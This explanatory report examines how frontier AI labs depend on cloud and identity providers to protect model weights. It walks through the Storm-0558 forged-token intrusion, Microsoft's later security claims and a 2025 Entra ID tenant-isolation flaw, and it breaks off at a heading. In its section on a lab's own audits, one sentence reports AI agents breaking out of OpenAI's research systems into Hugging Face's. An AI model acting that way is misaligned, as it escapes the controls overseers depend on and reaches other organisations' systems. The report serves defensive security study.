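# Inherited risk from the cloud and identity providers that host frontier AI work

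## What a frontier lab rents and whom it must trust

Cloud computing means renting processors, storage and networks from a company, called the cloud provider, that runs them in its own data centres. Each customer works in a tenant, a separated area within a shared service. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, rent on a very large scale. A lab may also rent the service its staff use to log in.

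A customer inherits risk from its provider, because a flaw in the provider's systems or a dishonest person on its staff can expose the customer even when the customer's own software has no flaws. For a frontier lab, the most valuable thing at stake is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes them as sequences of numbers in a file or series of files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model and, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, remove its safety training. She added that some researchers still kept weights on their laptops, and that she expected the files to move into data centres. That would give the people who run the data centres even more to guard.

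### Who hosts the labs

Cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which draws on company disclosures and press reports. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider from 2019 to 2023. Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* reports that the two companies renegotiated their contract in 2025 and that OpenAI has since bought capacity from several of Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI had planned to own data centres with partners under the name Stargate but now prefers long leases, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. Anthropic has also spread its contracts among several providers. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026)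 lists the largest of these contracts, based on the company's share-offering documents.

| Lab (autumn 2026) | Owns its data centres? | Who supplies the machines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; also deals with Amazon and Google | Epoch AI, September 2026; Built In |
| Anthropic | No | Amazon and Google; SpaceX and CoreWeave since 2026; also a contract with Microsoft | Epoch AI, September 2026; Observer, October 2026 |
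| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | Google | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Meta | Yes | Meta; contracts with Google, CoreWeave, Nebius and, reportedly, Oracle | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Yes, through SpaceX | SpaceX; Oracle in 2024 and probably since | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

Anthropic keeps adding suppliers and has signed dozens of contracts, some with former cryptocurrency miners and data-centre start-ups (The Indian Express, *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*). Volta had only just launched when it won a six-year contract (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*), so it had no security record to examine. In August, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in West Virginia from the developer Nscale (The Korea Times, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud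 deal*). Nscale had no binding commitments in September for the money to build that site, so a signed contract does not mean that a host already holds any weights. Once a host comes into use, the lab must assess its building, management software and support desk as well as those of its existing hosts.

Some hosts are also competitors. Google and Amazon both invest in and supply Anthropic, and Google develops rival models. According to Observer, Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that such overlapping roles can create incentives that do not fully match its own. The warning is commercial, but it also matters for security because a rival's technicians may run the machines that hold the model weights.

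The labs' models also run inside products that the cloud providers sell. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models to their customers, and Microsoft also offers OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that serving models this way took up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's computing in 2025. It notes that a developer may lack operational control over the machines involved, though they must hold the model's weights to run it.

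### The layers beneath a lab's software

A rented computing service has several layers. The lower ones handle the data, and the upper ones settle who may give orders about it.

The bottom layer consists of the building, the servers, AI chips and cables inside it, and the staff who maintain them. Each server has firmware, the built-in software that starts it, and usually a small separate controller that lets technicians restart or reinstall it remotely. Someone who controls this layer can replace the firmware, tap a connection or steal a drive. Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, but data in working memory is harder to protect. Several companies may share the layer. Two investors, Macquarie and GIC, will own Anthropic's new data centres in the United States and Anthropic will pay rent, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026).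 Mint's *Anthropic eyes second $45 billion Nscale deal* reports that Nscale would own and operate both the building and the chips under a second contract that the two companies are still negotiating.

The hypervisor runs above the hardware, dividing one physical machine into virtual machines and keeping them apart. A virtual machine looks like a whole computer to its user, but the hypervisor assigns its memory. Whoever controls the hypervisor can therefore normally read or alter that memory, pause the machine or copy its entire state. Processor features known as confidential computing aim to prevent this. Some providers rent out whole physical machines with no hypervisor. That removes the danger from other customers on the same machine, but the provider still controls the firmware and the network.

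The control plane is the provider's set of systems for creating, changing, deleting and granting access to customers' resources. A lab uses it to order a thousand servers or give a new team access to a storage area. Someone with enough rights in the control plane can copy a disk and attach the copy to another machine, or change who can read a storage area. Large clouds also offer a function that runs commands inside a customer's virtual machine through a helper program. An intruder who can use these functions does not need to break the hypervisor to reach the lab's data.

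Providers encrypt stored data and keep the keys in a key management service. Usually, one key encrypts the file, and a second key, which stays inside the service, encrypts the first. The second key often sits in a hardware security module, a device designed to use keys without letting anyone extract them. Someone who controls the service may be unable to copy the second key but can still use it to decrypt files. They can also destroy it, which would leave the lab unable to read its own weights. Many providers let customers manage their own keys. The customer then controls how the keys are used, but the provider usually still runs the service that uses them.

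The identity provider checks who a user or program is and confirms that identity to other systems. It may belong to the cloud provider, as Entra ID belongs to Microsoft, or to a specialist firm such as Okta. Whoever controls it can create a user, add that user to a group with access to the weights, or confirm an impostor as a real user. Every system that relies on the identity provider will accept these changes and false confirmations.

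The last group a lab must trust is the provider's support staff, who deal with locked accounts and technical faults. They can often see a customer's account details and the files attached to a request. Some can also reset a login or enter the customer's systems to diagnose a problem. Anyone who deceives or bribes one of them gains whatever access that worker's tools allow, without needing a software flaw.

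### Tokens and signing keys

After a user logs in, the identity provider issues a token, a piece of data that other systems accept as proof of identity, so the user doesn't have to type a password each time they open a file. A typical token lists the identity provider that issued it, the user, the tenant, the service it is valid for and the time it expires, followed by a digital signature. The user may also be a service account, which belongs to a program or shared function instead of a person.

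The signature works with a pair of keys. In RSA, a common scheme, the identity provider publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret as its signing key. It condenses the token's fields into a number *h* (with some standard padding) and computes the signature *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *h*^*d* by *n*. The service that receives the token computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and compares the result with the *h* it calculates from the token's fields. The two match if the holder of *d* signed exactly those fields. If someone alters a single letter of the user's name, *h* changes and the check fails. Working out *d* from the public numbers would require splitting *n* into its prime factors, which nobody can do in practice at the sizes in use.

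Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A thief who copies one from an engineer's laptop can act as that engineer on the service the token is valid for until it expires. Access tokens commonly expire after about an hour. With a longer-lived token, which programs use to fetch new ones, a thief can keep access for days or weeks unless the lab notices and cancels the session.

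Stealing the signing key is far worse, because the thief can then write a token for any user in any tenant the key covers, choose its expiry time and sign it on a private computer. No login takes place, so hardware login keys and password changes don't help, and the identity provider has no record of issuing the token. The services that receive the token usually check its signature without contacting the identity provider, and forgeries work until those services stop trusting the key. Intruders known as Storm-0558 forged tokens this way in 2023 with a stolen Microsoft key. A hardware security module makes the key much harder to steal, but someone who can order the module to sign can still obtain forged tokens while they have that access.

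### Opening one checkpoint

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) shows how these parts fit together at a real lab. In June 2024, OpenAI ran its research systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and managed staff identities with Entra ID. Kubernetes, a program that distributes work across many machines, managed the computing jobs. The account is partly out of date because OpenAI has since added other hosts, and its August 2026 posts on tighter security name neither a cloud provider nor an identity provider. The 2024 arrangement is still useful as an example. Suppose an engineer at a lab with this arrangement wants to open a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training.

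OpenAI built its own service, AccessManager, to manage access to storage that holds model weights. It requires several people to approve access, which expires after a set time. Azure, however, does the final authorisation for that storage. An approval in AccessManager therefore presumably becomes an entry in Azure's access rules, and a control-plane administrator could add such an entry without going through the lab's approvers.

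OpenAI's staff use physical login keys, according to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. Such a key checks that the site asking for the login is the real one, which defeats fake login pages. It does not stop someone at the identity provider, or a support worker with the right tools, from registering a second key in an engineer's name.

Entra ID can assess the risk of each new session and check for unusual logins. If it finds nothing wrong, it issues and signs a token. Anyone who holds the signing key or controls the issuing service could forge an identical token. Malicious software on the engineer's laptop could also copy the token, as could any system along the way that logs it.

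The engineer's program sends the token to the storage service with a request for the file. The service checks the signature, issuer, tenant and expiry time, then looks up whether this user may read this file. The provider wrote that check, and a mistake in it could let the service accept a token from the wrong issuer or another customer's tenant. Anyone who can add a public key to the service's trusted list can forge tokens that the service will accept. Some storage services also accept a master key instead of a token, and an administrator can retrieve that key through the control plane. OpenAI connected its weight storage to its own environment by a private link to reduce the storage's exposure to the internet. This hinders an outsider with a stolen token more than it hinders someone inside the provider.

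With ordinary cloud encryption, the storage service then asks the key management service to unlock the file's key, decrypts the checkpoint and sends it over an encrypted connection. The provider's software briefly handles the weights in readable form, so whoever controls that software can copy them. A lab can avoid this by encrypting the file before upload with a key that the provider never receives. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" but did not explain who would hold the keys.

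Finally, the weights load into a virtual machine and then into the memory of the AI chips. They have to be readable to be used. The lab's best protection here is the size of the weights, since a trillion numbers at two bytes each come to two terabytes. OpenAI's environment also blocks outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. Those blocks apply only to traffic that leaves the lab's own machines, so a person who controls the hypervisor can copy the memory and send it out over the provider's management network.

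The example is an inference from how the parts work, and OpenAI has reported no theft by any of these routes. But it shows that many of the routes to the file involve people the lab neither hires nor supervises.

### Why a lab's own audit stops short

Labs examine their own systems closely, increasingly with AI. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes models that review code changes, sort security alerts and search for wrong settings and accounts with too many permissions. OpenAI's *Defense factory playbook* lists source code, cloud records, deployment settings and records of who owns which service as inputs for such a search. A lab has all of these for its own systems, but it does not have the source code of its provider's hypervisor or token-checking software, so its AI cannot search that code for flaws.

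Brockman's test on his personal website shows the boundary between what a customer can check and fix and what it must trust its providers to handle. The site ran on Amazon's cloud behind Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic. In about 15 minutes, an OpenAI model found 13 issues, including an outdated code library and an unencrypted connection between the two companies. The model then repaired the site, partly by changing settings in Cloudflare's control panel. The problems Brockman names were all in code or settings he could change himself. The audit could not have shown whether Cloudflare's or Amazon's internal systems were sound.

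Outside testers face much the same limit. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company hired the security firm SpecterOps to stage attacks across its corporate, cloud and production systems. Such a test can expose a badly configured tenant, but the lab cannot authorize testers to attack the provider's staff or the machines that sign tokens. The provider is responsible for both under the shared-responsibility model, the providers' scheme for dividing security duties with customers.

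Logs have a similar gap. A provider normally gives customers a record of logins, administrative commands and file access in their own tenant, though customers must turn on some of this logging. The provider keeps the records of the physical machines, the signing systems and the support staff's tools. If someone opens the checkpoint with a forged token, the lab's storage log will show the engineer's name. An analyst might notice an odd time or network address, or a file access with no login before it, but could not confirm the forgery without the provider's help.

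OpenAI's latest measures mostly strengthen the systems it controls itself. After its AI agents broke out of its research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI imposed stricter isolation on risky workloads, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and set out to collect better security logs. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the aim as ensuring that one compromised workload cannot by itself open a path to the internet. This would also slow an intruder who entered through the provider and landed in a single workload, but it would do much less against one who held the control plane.

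A lab has to ask its providers to secure the layers beneath its own. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for guaranteed isolation between tenants and better data-centre security, and the company later said it was working with its Stargate partners on physical safeguards and hardware-backed protection. The highest level of a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND requires a lab to withstand a state that has made it a priority target. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on the subject, argued that reaching that level would require the labs, the large cloud companies and the US government to work together. In May 2025, she informally estimated that most frontier labs were somewhere between the second and third levels.

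## The theft of a Microsoft signing key by Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, intruders read the email of American officials who handled relations with China. They signed forged login tokens with a stolen Microsoft key, and Microsoft's mail service accepted the tokens without the officials' passwords. The fullest public account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of government officials and private security experts, spoke to 20 organisations, including Microsoft, its main competitors and several victims. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

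Microsoft calls the intruders Storm-0558. The group has been active since about 2000, and several of the Board's sources linked it to the Chinese state. Google's analysts connected at least one entity tied to the group with the people who broke into Google and dozens of other companies in 2009, and with the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, which makes devices that generate login codes. Stealing a signing key fits the interests of the 2009 intruders, who had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept their keys.

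Microsoft counted 22 victim organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The organisations included the State Department, the Commerce Department, three think tanks and four foreign government bodies. The individuals included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft dated the first access to 15 May, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier.

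The Board names no frontier lab among the victims, and the intruders took email, not model weights. The case still matters to labs because the intruders got in without any mistake by the victims, and no setting the victims controlled would have made Microsoft's mail service reject the tokens.

### An old key that stayed in service

Microsoft runs two identity systems. The consumer system, which is more than 20 years old, handles personal accounts, such as those used for Outlook.com. The other, now called Entra ID, handles company and government accounts. Each system has its own signing keys, and a consumer key should sign tokens only for consumer services.

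Providers limit the damage from a stolen key by rotating keys, which means introducing a new key and then refusing tokens signed with the old one. Microsoft had automated rotation in its enterprise system and meant to do the same in its consumer system, where staff still replaced keys by hand and did so infrequently. After the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys altogether. It had no automatic way to alert the responsible teams that an old key was still active.

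One of these keys dated from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed this after running into difficulties while strengthening its consumer key systems. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz, used an internet archive to trace the matching public key, whose certificate was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021. Microsoft's services still trusted the key in June 2023, presumably because they checked whether it was on the list of valid keys but not whether its certificate had expired.

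A consumer key should not have worked on a government mailbox. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. Customers wanted to build applications that accepted both personal and work accounts, so in September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both systems at one web address, known as a common endpoint. It updated its documentation to explain which keys were valid for which accounts, but it did not update the software kits that developers used to check tokens. The kits confirmed that a key on the list had produced the signature, but developers had to check for themselves whether that key was valid for that type of account.

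Microsoft's mail developers moved to the common endpoint in 2022. They assumed that the kit did the whole check, so they added no checks of their own. If Storm-0558 already had the key by then, as Microsoft suspects, this routine change in a different part of the company made the key far more powerful about a year after the theft.

### Why the forgery needed both the key and the flaw

To open the mailbox of a State Department official, Storm-0558 filled in a token with the official's details and signed it with the stolen key. The mail service checked the signature against the matching public key from the common endpoint and found it valid, because the stolen key was genuine. The service should then have compared the issuer named in the token with the issuer listed beside the key. The 2016 key was listed under the tenant that Microsoft uses for personal accounts, while the official's mailbox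 belonged to the State Department's tenant. The service should have rejected the token because of this mismatch, but it didn't compare the issuers.

Even with a proper check, the stolen key would have worked on consumer mailboxes. But the Board found that the intrusion would have been far narrower, sparing the State Department, the Commerce Department and every other enterprise customer.

The flaw would have been of little use without the key, because only someone who could sign new tokens could use it to impersonate an official. An outsider could have sent the mail service a genuine consumer token from Microsoft, but that token would have named the outsider, and changing the name would have invalidated the signature.

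With the key and the flaw, Storm-0558 could access essentially any account in the world on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that the combination worked, but it suspects trial and error and believes the group experimented in test tenants. Wiz reports that the group forged tokens for the web version of Outlook and used them to obtain valid Exchange Online tokens. According to the Board's report, Microsoft found a design flaw in the function that issued such tokens.

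### How the State Department noticed

On 15 June 2023, the State Department's security staff saw unusual access to its mail systems. The next day, a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", produced several alerts. The rule used the MailItemsAccessed log, which tracks mailbox access, to look for departures from each application's normal behaviour. The token had a valid signature and named a real user, but this could not hide that the program opening the mailbox behaved differently from the programs that usually did so.

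The alerts could have had an innocent cause, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft on Friday, 16 June. By the following Monday they had identified six affected accounts, some belonging to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. They later found seven more.

Microsoft took another ten days to work out how the intruders had gained access. It first assumed that they had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. Following Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices to search for stolen tokens. On 26 June, Microsoft noticed that its identity system had not issued the tokens and that they were signed with the 2016 key. It began an overnight investigation and gave the incident its highest urgency rating. The Board's report dates the key's invalidation to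 24 June and does not explain why this came before the discovery.

Microsoft's own system no longer signed anything with the old key, so any token that carried its signature was a forgery. Microsoft could therefore find other victims by searching its logs for these tokens. Most victims could not have found the intrusion themselves, and some did not believe the warnings. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed it without using the link and did not learn until a month later, from the FBI, that someone had read his mail.

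The State Department had the MailItemsAccessed log because it paid for a premium government licence called G5. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the same logging. Few organisations that had this very large log studied it in detail, but the State Department's analysts had spent three years learning what unusual mailbox access looked like.

The Commerce Department did not have the licence. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on 23 June and switched on the detailed log, but the log recorded only activity from then on. Microsoft could not supply data for the earlier weeks because it had not collected it for a customer without the licence. It first told the department that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but audit records it provided later showed that the first access was on 6 June. The department asked for the internal logs from which Microsoft had learned some of this,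 but received a portion of its own audit records and some network addresses to search for. It could not fully assess which data it had lost. British investigators had the same problem when they tried to verify Microsoft's account of earlier access.

The federal cybersecurity agency CISA later imitated the intruders' method of downloading mail. Without the stolen key, it could not reproduce the forgery, but it concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the log. This suggests that a lab might notice a forged token in an engineer's name when an unfamiliar program presents it, if the lab keeps a record of which programs and machines normally open its model weights. The provider's log of file access would need to be detailed enough and already switched on. This extends a finding about email to file storage, which the Board did not examine.

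### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 had obtained the key, including that an insider had copied it when it was created and that the group had a quantum computer able to break this kind of cryptography. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that nobody could repeat it, and that Microsoft would notice if someone tried. The investigation was still going on nine months after the discovery.

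In September 2023, Microsoft published a possible explanation of how Storm-0558 got the key. It said a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory that engineers use to find faults. The system should have removed the signing key from the snapshot, but a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of different operations, left it in. Microsoft's scanning tools missed the key, and the dump went from the isolated production network to a debugging area on the corporate network. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that area. Microsoft said it no longer had logs that could show the theft but called this "the most probable mechanism".

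Microsoft had not found any crash dump that contained the key. It realised soon after publication that its published account was inaccurate and told the Board so in November 2023, but it corrected the post only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It also revised its explanation of the race condition, which had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump contained the key. Its leading hypothesis, which no log or recovered file supports, remained that the key had left the signing environment through operational errors and that the thief had reached it through an engineer's account.

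Microsoft told the Board that the errors in the post were "not material", but the Board disagreed. For half a year, customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw, and they judged their own risk on that basis. The Board also left open whether the thief had taken other keys. Even before the correction, Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised Microsoft's openness but found that the post raised as many questions as it answered.

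The engineer in Microsoft's account of the theft came from Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile network company that Microsoft bought in April 2020. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer a corporate login, and the device connected to its network. The intruders captured a token and used it to pose as the engineer. Between April and August 2021 they looked through internal documents, and Microsoft concluded that they wanted information about how Azure is managed and about identity systems.

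Microsoft believes this intrusion probably led to the theft of the key, because it knows of no other intrusion by Storm-0558 into its network before 2023. The timing and the group's interests fit, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the intrusion to the theft. If Microsoft is right, the breach of the State Department's mail began with a laptop at a company Microsoft did not yet own. A lab has no practical way to examine the devices of every company its cloud provider buys.

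### The controls at Google, Amazon and Oracle

After the 2009 attacks, other large providers redesigned their identity systems on the assumption that someone would try to steal their keys. The Board described three of these designs based on its meetings with the companies, and its report mentions no technical tests of them. The last column of the table below applies the Board's descriptions to the chain of failures at Microsoft.

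| Provider | Control that the company described | Link it would have broken |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Records tokens in a database at issue and checks them against it, as far as possible | Storm-0558's tokens would have had no entry in the database |
| Google | Rotates keys automatically where possible | The 2016 key would have stopped working years before 2023 |
| Amazon Web Services | Has customers sign each request with a narrow key derived for the purpose, without bearer tokens | No one key would have signed tokens for every customer |
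| Oracle | Requires each tenant to sign its requests with its own pair of keys | A key from the consumer system could not have signed the State Department's requests |

Google's database addresses the forgery most directly. A token forged with the real key passes an ordinary signature check, but a service that uses the database also checks whether the provider issued the token. A thief would then have to add a false entry to the database as well as steal the key. In Microsoft's case, the database check would have had to happen before the mail system exchanged a forged token for a valid one, because Microsoft's own system would have issued the new token.

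The Board noted that a provider cannot use this control for outside services that rely on its logins. So if a lab writes its own tool for approving access to weights and lets staff log in through a cloud provider, the tool generally has to trust the signature.

Amazon's design removes the most valuable target. Someone who intercepts a signed request can at most repeat the same action, whereas a stolen bearer token works for anything it covers. Amazon must still hold secrets to verify the signatures, and their theft could be very serious. Oracle can verify a tenant's signature with a public key, which doesn't need to be kept secret, but an intruder who could register a new public key in the tenant's name would still gain access.

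The Board also recommended keeping signing keys in isolated systems such as hardware security modules and using the same token-checking library across all of a provider's services. Some providers also put private data in each token, so they can raise an alarm when a forger who doesn't know about the data leaves it out. The Board regarded this only as a useful warning sign, because a careful forger might copy the data from a real token. At least one large provider already used each of the recommended practices, which weakens any argument that Microsoft faced an unsolved technical problem.

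Frontier labs now spread their work across several clouds, so the same weights may be protected by several of these designs at once, and a thief needs only one copy. A lab that stores a checkpoint with a second provider must therefore also trust that provider's identity system, however good the first provider's is.

### How far the key could have reached

Storm-0558 used the stolen key to access email, but Wiz argued in July 2023 that the group could have done much more with it. Wiz compared old and current versions of the public-key lists that Microsoft publishes for different types of application. It found the stolen key's public half on two lists, one for applications that accept personal accounts and one for applications that accept both personal and work accounts. Wiz concluded that Storm-0558 could have forged tokens for SharePoint, Teams and OneDrive, and for other companies' applications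 that offer a "Login with Microsoft" button.

The accounts exposed by a forged token depended on the application. If the application accepted only personal accounts, the thief could impersonate any user. If it also accepted work accounts and checked the issuer properly, the thief could impersonate only users with personal accounts. If it lacked that check, as Microsoft's mail service did, work accounts were also at risk. Wiz found that the key did not work for applications restricted to a single organisation or for those using an older version of Microsoft's login system.

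Microsoft told CRN, a trade publication, that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild" (CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*). That does not contradict Wiz, which described what the key made possible and did not claim that anyone had done it. Microsoft's reply is reassuring only to the extent that someone could have detected such an attack. A forged token has no record of being issued, and Wiz pointed out that most applications do not log which key signed a token. Microsoft could search its own services, but the owners of many other applications had no such records to search.

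The Board later reached a conclusion similar to Wiz's, reporting that the key could have given access to other Microsoft applications and to outside applications that accepted it by design or because of faulty checks. Microsoft said it was confident, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, that the intrusion affected only Exchange Online. It believes Storm-0558 limited its targets to avoid detection.

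Some risk may have remained after Microsoft revoked the key. An intruder who had already entered an application could have created a separate access key there, which would have kept working. Applications that stored an old copy of Microsoft's public-key list could also have kept accepting forged tokens until someone refreshed the list.

For a lab, the limits that Wiz found are somewhat reassuring. Developers would normally restrict an internal tool that controls model weights to the lab's own organisation, and in that case the stolen consumer key would not have worked on it. The key could still have opened the mail of a lab that used Exchange Online, and perhaps its shared documents and chat, where engineers may discuss passwords, network plans and unfixed flaws. A stolen enterprise key would be much more dangerous, because internal tools have to accept tokens signed with the keys used for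 the lab's own staff. The Board reported no theft of an enterprise key, though it could not establish what else the thief had taken.

### The Midnight Blizzard intrusion

In January 2024, while the Board was still at work, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, in which a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had accessed highly sensitive corporate email accounts. The US government attributes the group to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Nearly two months later, Microsoft said the group had also accessed some of its source code repositories and internal systems.

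This intrusion was outside the Board's remit, and the Board discussed it only briefly. The Board was troubled that a second state had broken into Microsoft within months of the first, and saw this as a sign that the company had not yet given security enough priority.

Storm-0558 used its key directly on customers' accounts. The Board does not report that Midnight Blizzard did anything similar, but source code and internal email can help an intruder prepare an attack. For example, an intruder who can read the provider's token-checking code may find another missing check before the provider does. The Board does not say which repositories Midnight Blizzard entered, so it is unknown whether they included any identity code.

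### What Microsoft says it has changed

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023. Microsoft promised to move its signing keys into hardened hardware security modules and confidential computing. Its security chief, Charlie Bell, said the company would also automate key rotation "with no potential for human access", SecurityWeek reported.

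In September 2024, Microsoft said it had completed part of this. Its consumer and enterprise identity systems now used hardware security modules to generate, store and automatically rotate the keys for access tokens, according to a statement by Bell in TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. The change covered Microsoft's public and US government clouds. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) repeated the claim and added that the company protected the keys with an isolation feature in Windows.

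If the claim is correct, Microsoft has addressed two of the failures of 2021. Key rotation no longer depends on staff who might postpone it after an outage. The crash-dump route should also be closed, because a key that stays inside a hardware module never enters the memory of the program that crashes. Microsoft has strengthened its key storage, but it has not established that the key left in a crash dump, so it cannot show that it closed the route the thief took. The machines that can make the module sign also need protection.

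Microsoft has been moving these signing machines into confidential computing. Its web page on the initiative's progress, which draws on a report from November 2025, puts the share of Entra ID signing machines already moved at about 95 per cent. On the same page, Microsoft gives its progress on several other points that the Board had raised:

- Microsoft's standard software kits check more than 94 per cent of the Entra ID tokens used within the company. The figure excludes the checks that customers' own applications make.
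- Microsoft has introduced "stateful" validation, the approach that Google uses, "with high coverage for critical tokens".
- It has divided many types of signing key into smaller groups, so that one stolen key should reach fewer accounts.
- It collects security logs from its production systems centrally and keeps them for two years. The Board had recommended keeping records of access to a signing key for the key's whole active life and at least two years after it expires.
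- Since January 2025, it has published 53 flaws in its cloud services that customers did not need to fix themselves. Providers often leave such flaws unannounced, and the Board had asked them to stop doing so.

These percentages are hard to turn into a level of risk. The 2023 intrusion needed one old key and one faulty service, and a high average does not show whether the most dangerous exceptions remain. Wide use of the software kits would also have offered little protection in 2023, because the mail developers relied on a Microsoft kit that lacked the necessary check. Microsoft has since added the check, so wide use of the kits should help more now.

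Microsoft released its most recent progress report in July 2026. The announcement, *Securing our future* (2026), says that login methods resistant to fake login pages cover 99.97 per cent of user and device combinations. Microsoft also reports isolating 98.7 per cent of the credentials that an intruder could use to move between parts of its systems, up from about 94 per cent in April 2025. The announcement gives no new figure for the storage or rotation of signing keys. The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three of the programme's objectives as having met their targets, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. In April 2025, five of the 28 objectives were close to completion and eleven had made significant progress, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft warns that the objectives may change over time, so the two counts may not be strictly comparable.

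Microsoft also describes a new AI system that examines a cloud service's code, identity settings and network together to find faults that become dangerous only in combination, as the old key and the missing issuer check did. The company says its engineers confirmed more than 90 per cent of the findings, but that figure doesn't measure how many dangerous combinations the system missed.

All these figures come from Microsoft, and its announcement and progress pages name no outside body that has verified them. Rob Joyce, a member of the Board and then the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, wrote in April 2024 that he had seen "significant effort by Microsoft" to clear away outdated technology and improve its basic security (Joyce 2024, *Cyber Safety Review Board*). The first progress report had not yet appeared, so his remark cannot confirm the later claims. The Board had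 recommended a firmer check, in which CISA would review every year which of the identity controls each major provider to the government had put in place, publish the results and name any company that refused to answer.

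## The 2025 flaw in Microsoft Entra ID's separation of tenants

In July 2025, 20 months after Microsoft announced its security programme, the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way to act as an administrator in almost any organisation's Entra ID tenant. He used a genuine token that Microsoft had issued for his own test tenant, not a stolen key or password, and an old Microsoft interface also accepted it for other tenants. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema called this the most impactful Entra ID flaw he would probably ever find.

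Microsoft fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-55241) three days after Mollema reported it, and says it found no abuse. Mollema could not test Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate versions of the service for particular countries or governments. They have their own signing keys, so he thought an attack on them from the public cloud was unlikely to work. He suspected that one tenant inside a national cloud could have attacked another, but called this speculation.

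### The Actor token and the token around it

Cloud services often act for a user in the background. For example, when an administrator creates certain groups through Exchange Online, Exchange must add the group to Entra ID on the administrator's behalf. Entra ID then has to identify both the service making the request and the user that service is acting for.

Microsoft's internal solution used two tokens. Exchange first obtained an Actor token from an old Microsoft service called the Access Control Service. Entra ID signed this token, which identified Exchange and the tenant it came from and marked Exchange as trusted to act for other people. Exchange then created a second, unsigned token that named the user and contained the Actor token. Mollema calls this outer token an impersonation token.

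Some press reports confused the Actor token with the unsigned wrapper around it. The Stack, a technology news site, described Actor tokens as unsigned. Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, correctly described an unsigned wrapper in one passage but called the Actor token itself unsigned in another. In the attack, an outsider could not forge an Actor token, but anyone who had obtained a real one could write whatever they liked in the wrapper.

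Even within a single tenant, the holder of an Actor token could therefore pose for 24 hours as any user to the service for which Microsoft had issued it, and nobody could cancel the token early. Microsoft meant the tokens for its own services, but companies that kept some mailboxes on their own servers and others in Microsoft's cloud could hold a credential that let their own servers act as Exchange. Mollema came across Actor tokens while studying such arrangements.

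Microsoft already knew that designs of this kind were dangerous. Six days before Mollema's report, *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) described services that could reach customers' content without proof that a user was involved. Kannan, a deputy security chief at Microsoft, warned that a leaked token or a compromised service could then do much more damage. He wrote that more than 200 engineers had helped remove over 1,000 such cases from Microsoft 365. Mollema objected that Microsoft did not disclose how many services still used the old method.

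### The missing tenant check

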